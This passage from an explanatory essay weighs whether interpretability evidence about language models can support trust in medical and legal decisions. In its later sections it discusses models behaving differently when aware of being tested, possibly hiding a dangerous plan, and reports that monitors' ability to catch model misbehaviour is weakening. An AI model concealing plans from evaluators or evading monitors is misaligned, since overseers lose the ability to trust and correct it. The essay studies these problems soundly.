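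That is about the clearest view anyone has had of a general rule inside a language model, and the model was a tiny one that did arithmetic. Nobody has found a comparably complete procedure inside a model for deciding when a fact about a patient should stop a prescription. Larger models contain recognisable procedures, including one that tracks when a line of text is about to end, but medicine has no formula for checking such a procedure.

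### Objections to the argument

One objection is that information can be present in a system that understands nothing. Scientists can find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no explicit variable for them, but nobody says the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT stores its board in a simple, readable form and that changing this stored board changes its moves. The effect on its moves is the stronger evidence. They also found that the directions representing neighbouring squares lay close together, like a map of the board. They admit this may come partly from the probing method, since the first team had seen a fainter pattern even with probes built on random data.

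Othello also has only 64 squares and no hidden information, so it is a poor guide to how a model handles hospital cases. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game. The second team guessed that simpler rules were good enough by then. A system may therefore keep track of the facts in one part of a case and use a shortcut in another.

Beckmann and Queloz worry most that a model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some sound and some crude, that all work at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates a total of about 92, others compute that the last digit is 5 and that the last two digits are 95, and together they give the right answer. In logic problems, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed an argument's form, but others that responded to its content could override it. The model they studied was more likely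 to accept a valid argument about apples being fruits than an equally valid one about apples being institutions.

A prescription renewal service could have a sound mechanism for handling pregnancy and still approve lisinopril for a pregnant patient because she wrote that her doctor had already agreed. Finding that mechanism would not show that it produced the decision in her case. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's understanding can't support the kind of trust people give to one another.

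Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can notice a shortcut and override it with a more general principle. People at their best can do this, but the federal judges who were swayed by a war criminal's character apparently did not notice their shortcut. A doctor and a model may differ less in whether they have shortcuts than in how much is known about when those shortcuts take over.

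Beckmann and Queloz also thought that models had more trouble discovering new principles on the spot than applying ones learned in training. They pointed to the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were easy for people but not for models. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9 percent on the third version of that test, which removes most of the support for this point.

### Explanations that leave something out

An internal explanation can be correct but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. He isn't a known sports figure, and the model replied that it couldn't tell. They found a group of features for "can't answer" that seems to be active by default. When a name is familiar to the model, such as Michael Jordan's, other features switch this group off. When the researchers boosted those other features, the model named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

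The same mechanism may explain why the model attributed a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had not written it. It seems to have recognised his name and answered as if it had information about his publications. In a renewal service, familiarity with lisinopril could likewise suppress a "can't answer" response even though the service has very little information about the patient.

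One check on this account failed. If unfamiliar-name features cause refusals, activating them when the model was asked about Michael Jordan should have made it refuse, and apparently it did not. The researchers also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. An expert who showed a court only the successful interventions would have made the explanation look better supported than it was.

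Newer internal measurements raise similar problems. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its behaviour tests. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

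cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspected a test and therefore asked one extra question would count the same as one that hid a dangerous plan, so the 43 percent figure doesn't show how often the model behaved better than usual. Rerunning the transcripts with the awareness suppressed would give a better estimate, if the suppression changed nothing else.

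Internal evidence may become more important. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor usually reads a model's actions and written reasoning. If those become less informative, the model's activations are one of the few other sources of evidence.

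### What a judge would ask

Suppose the maker of an AI system tells a court that the system's analysis of the lisinopril patient's records is reliable because an attribution graph shows the model using the date she stopped taking the drug. The judge needs evidence about this particular case, which the graph provides and an error rate does not. But the judge should still ask the same questions about the graph as about any other expert method.

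An expert can measure a probe's error rate by testing it on several hundred labelled messages. Even if the rate is low, most of the probe's alarms can be false when the fact it detects is rare. For example, a probe for pregnancy might be right 99 percent of the time, both for patients who are pregnant and for those who are not. If 50 of 10,000 messages come from pregnant patients, the probe will correctly flag about 50 messages and wrongly flag about 100, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

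An attribution graph is harder to score, because nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. The figure of one in four is how often the graphs satisfied the researchers who made them, and we don't know how many of those graphs were wrong. The figure does suggest that finding no problem in a graph is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose a judge sees a 50 percent chance that the system used an improper shortcut, and a graph would reveal such a shortcut a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the graph shows no shortcut, the chance falls only to 0.375 ÷ 0.875, or about 43 percent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

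*Can someone else reproduce it?* Beckmann and Queloz repeated part of the Othello analysis using the second team's probes, which is easy with a small public model. For graphs of a large model, people have to label and group the features, and two experts might do this differently. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before running the interventions, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the result. A court could also have two experts analyse the same answer independently.

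*Has anyone validated the method on similar cases?* Success on a textbook case of pre-eclampsia is weak evidence that the method will work on a long file with conflicting dates. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku are also weak evidence about a model released two years later, and even an analysis of the company's own system could be out of date after an update. To validate the method, the expert would have to plant known facts and shortcuts in many similar files, then count how often the method found them.

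*Can the other side test it?* The patient's lawyer can run paired cases with an ordinary account, but probes and interventions require access to the model's internal values, which companies with closed models usually keep private. The access mentioned in the note to draft Rule 707 would not help if it meant only an account that returns answers. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, who could examine the model under a confidentiality order. Without some such arrangement, only the company could provide evidence of what happened inside its product.

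It is unclear whether any court, medical board or audit regulator has accepted evidence from inside a model. A board could already make modest use of it. If an interpretability team reported that a renewal service seemed to respond to blurred photographs, the board could check this with a paired-case test, without having to trust the team's reading of the activations. The auditor whose tool missed the wholesaler's side letter has even less need of such evidence, because the fault was in ordinary scoring software that anyone at the firm could have read.
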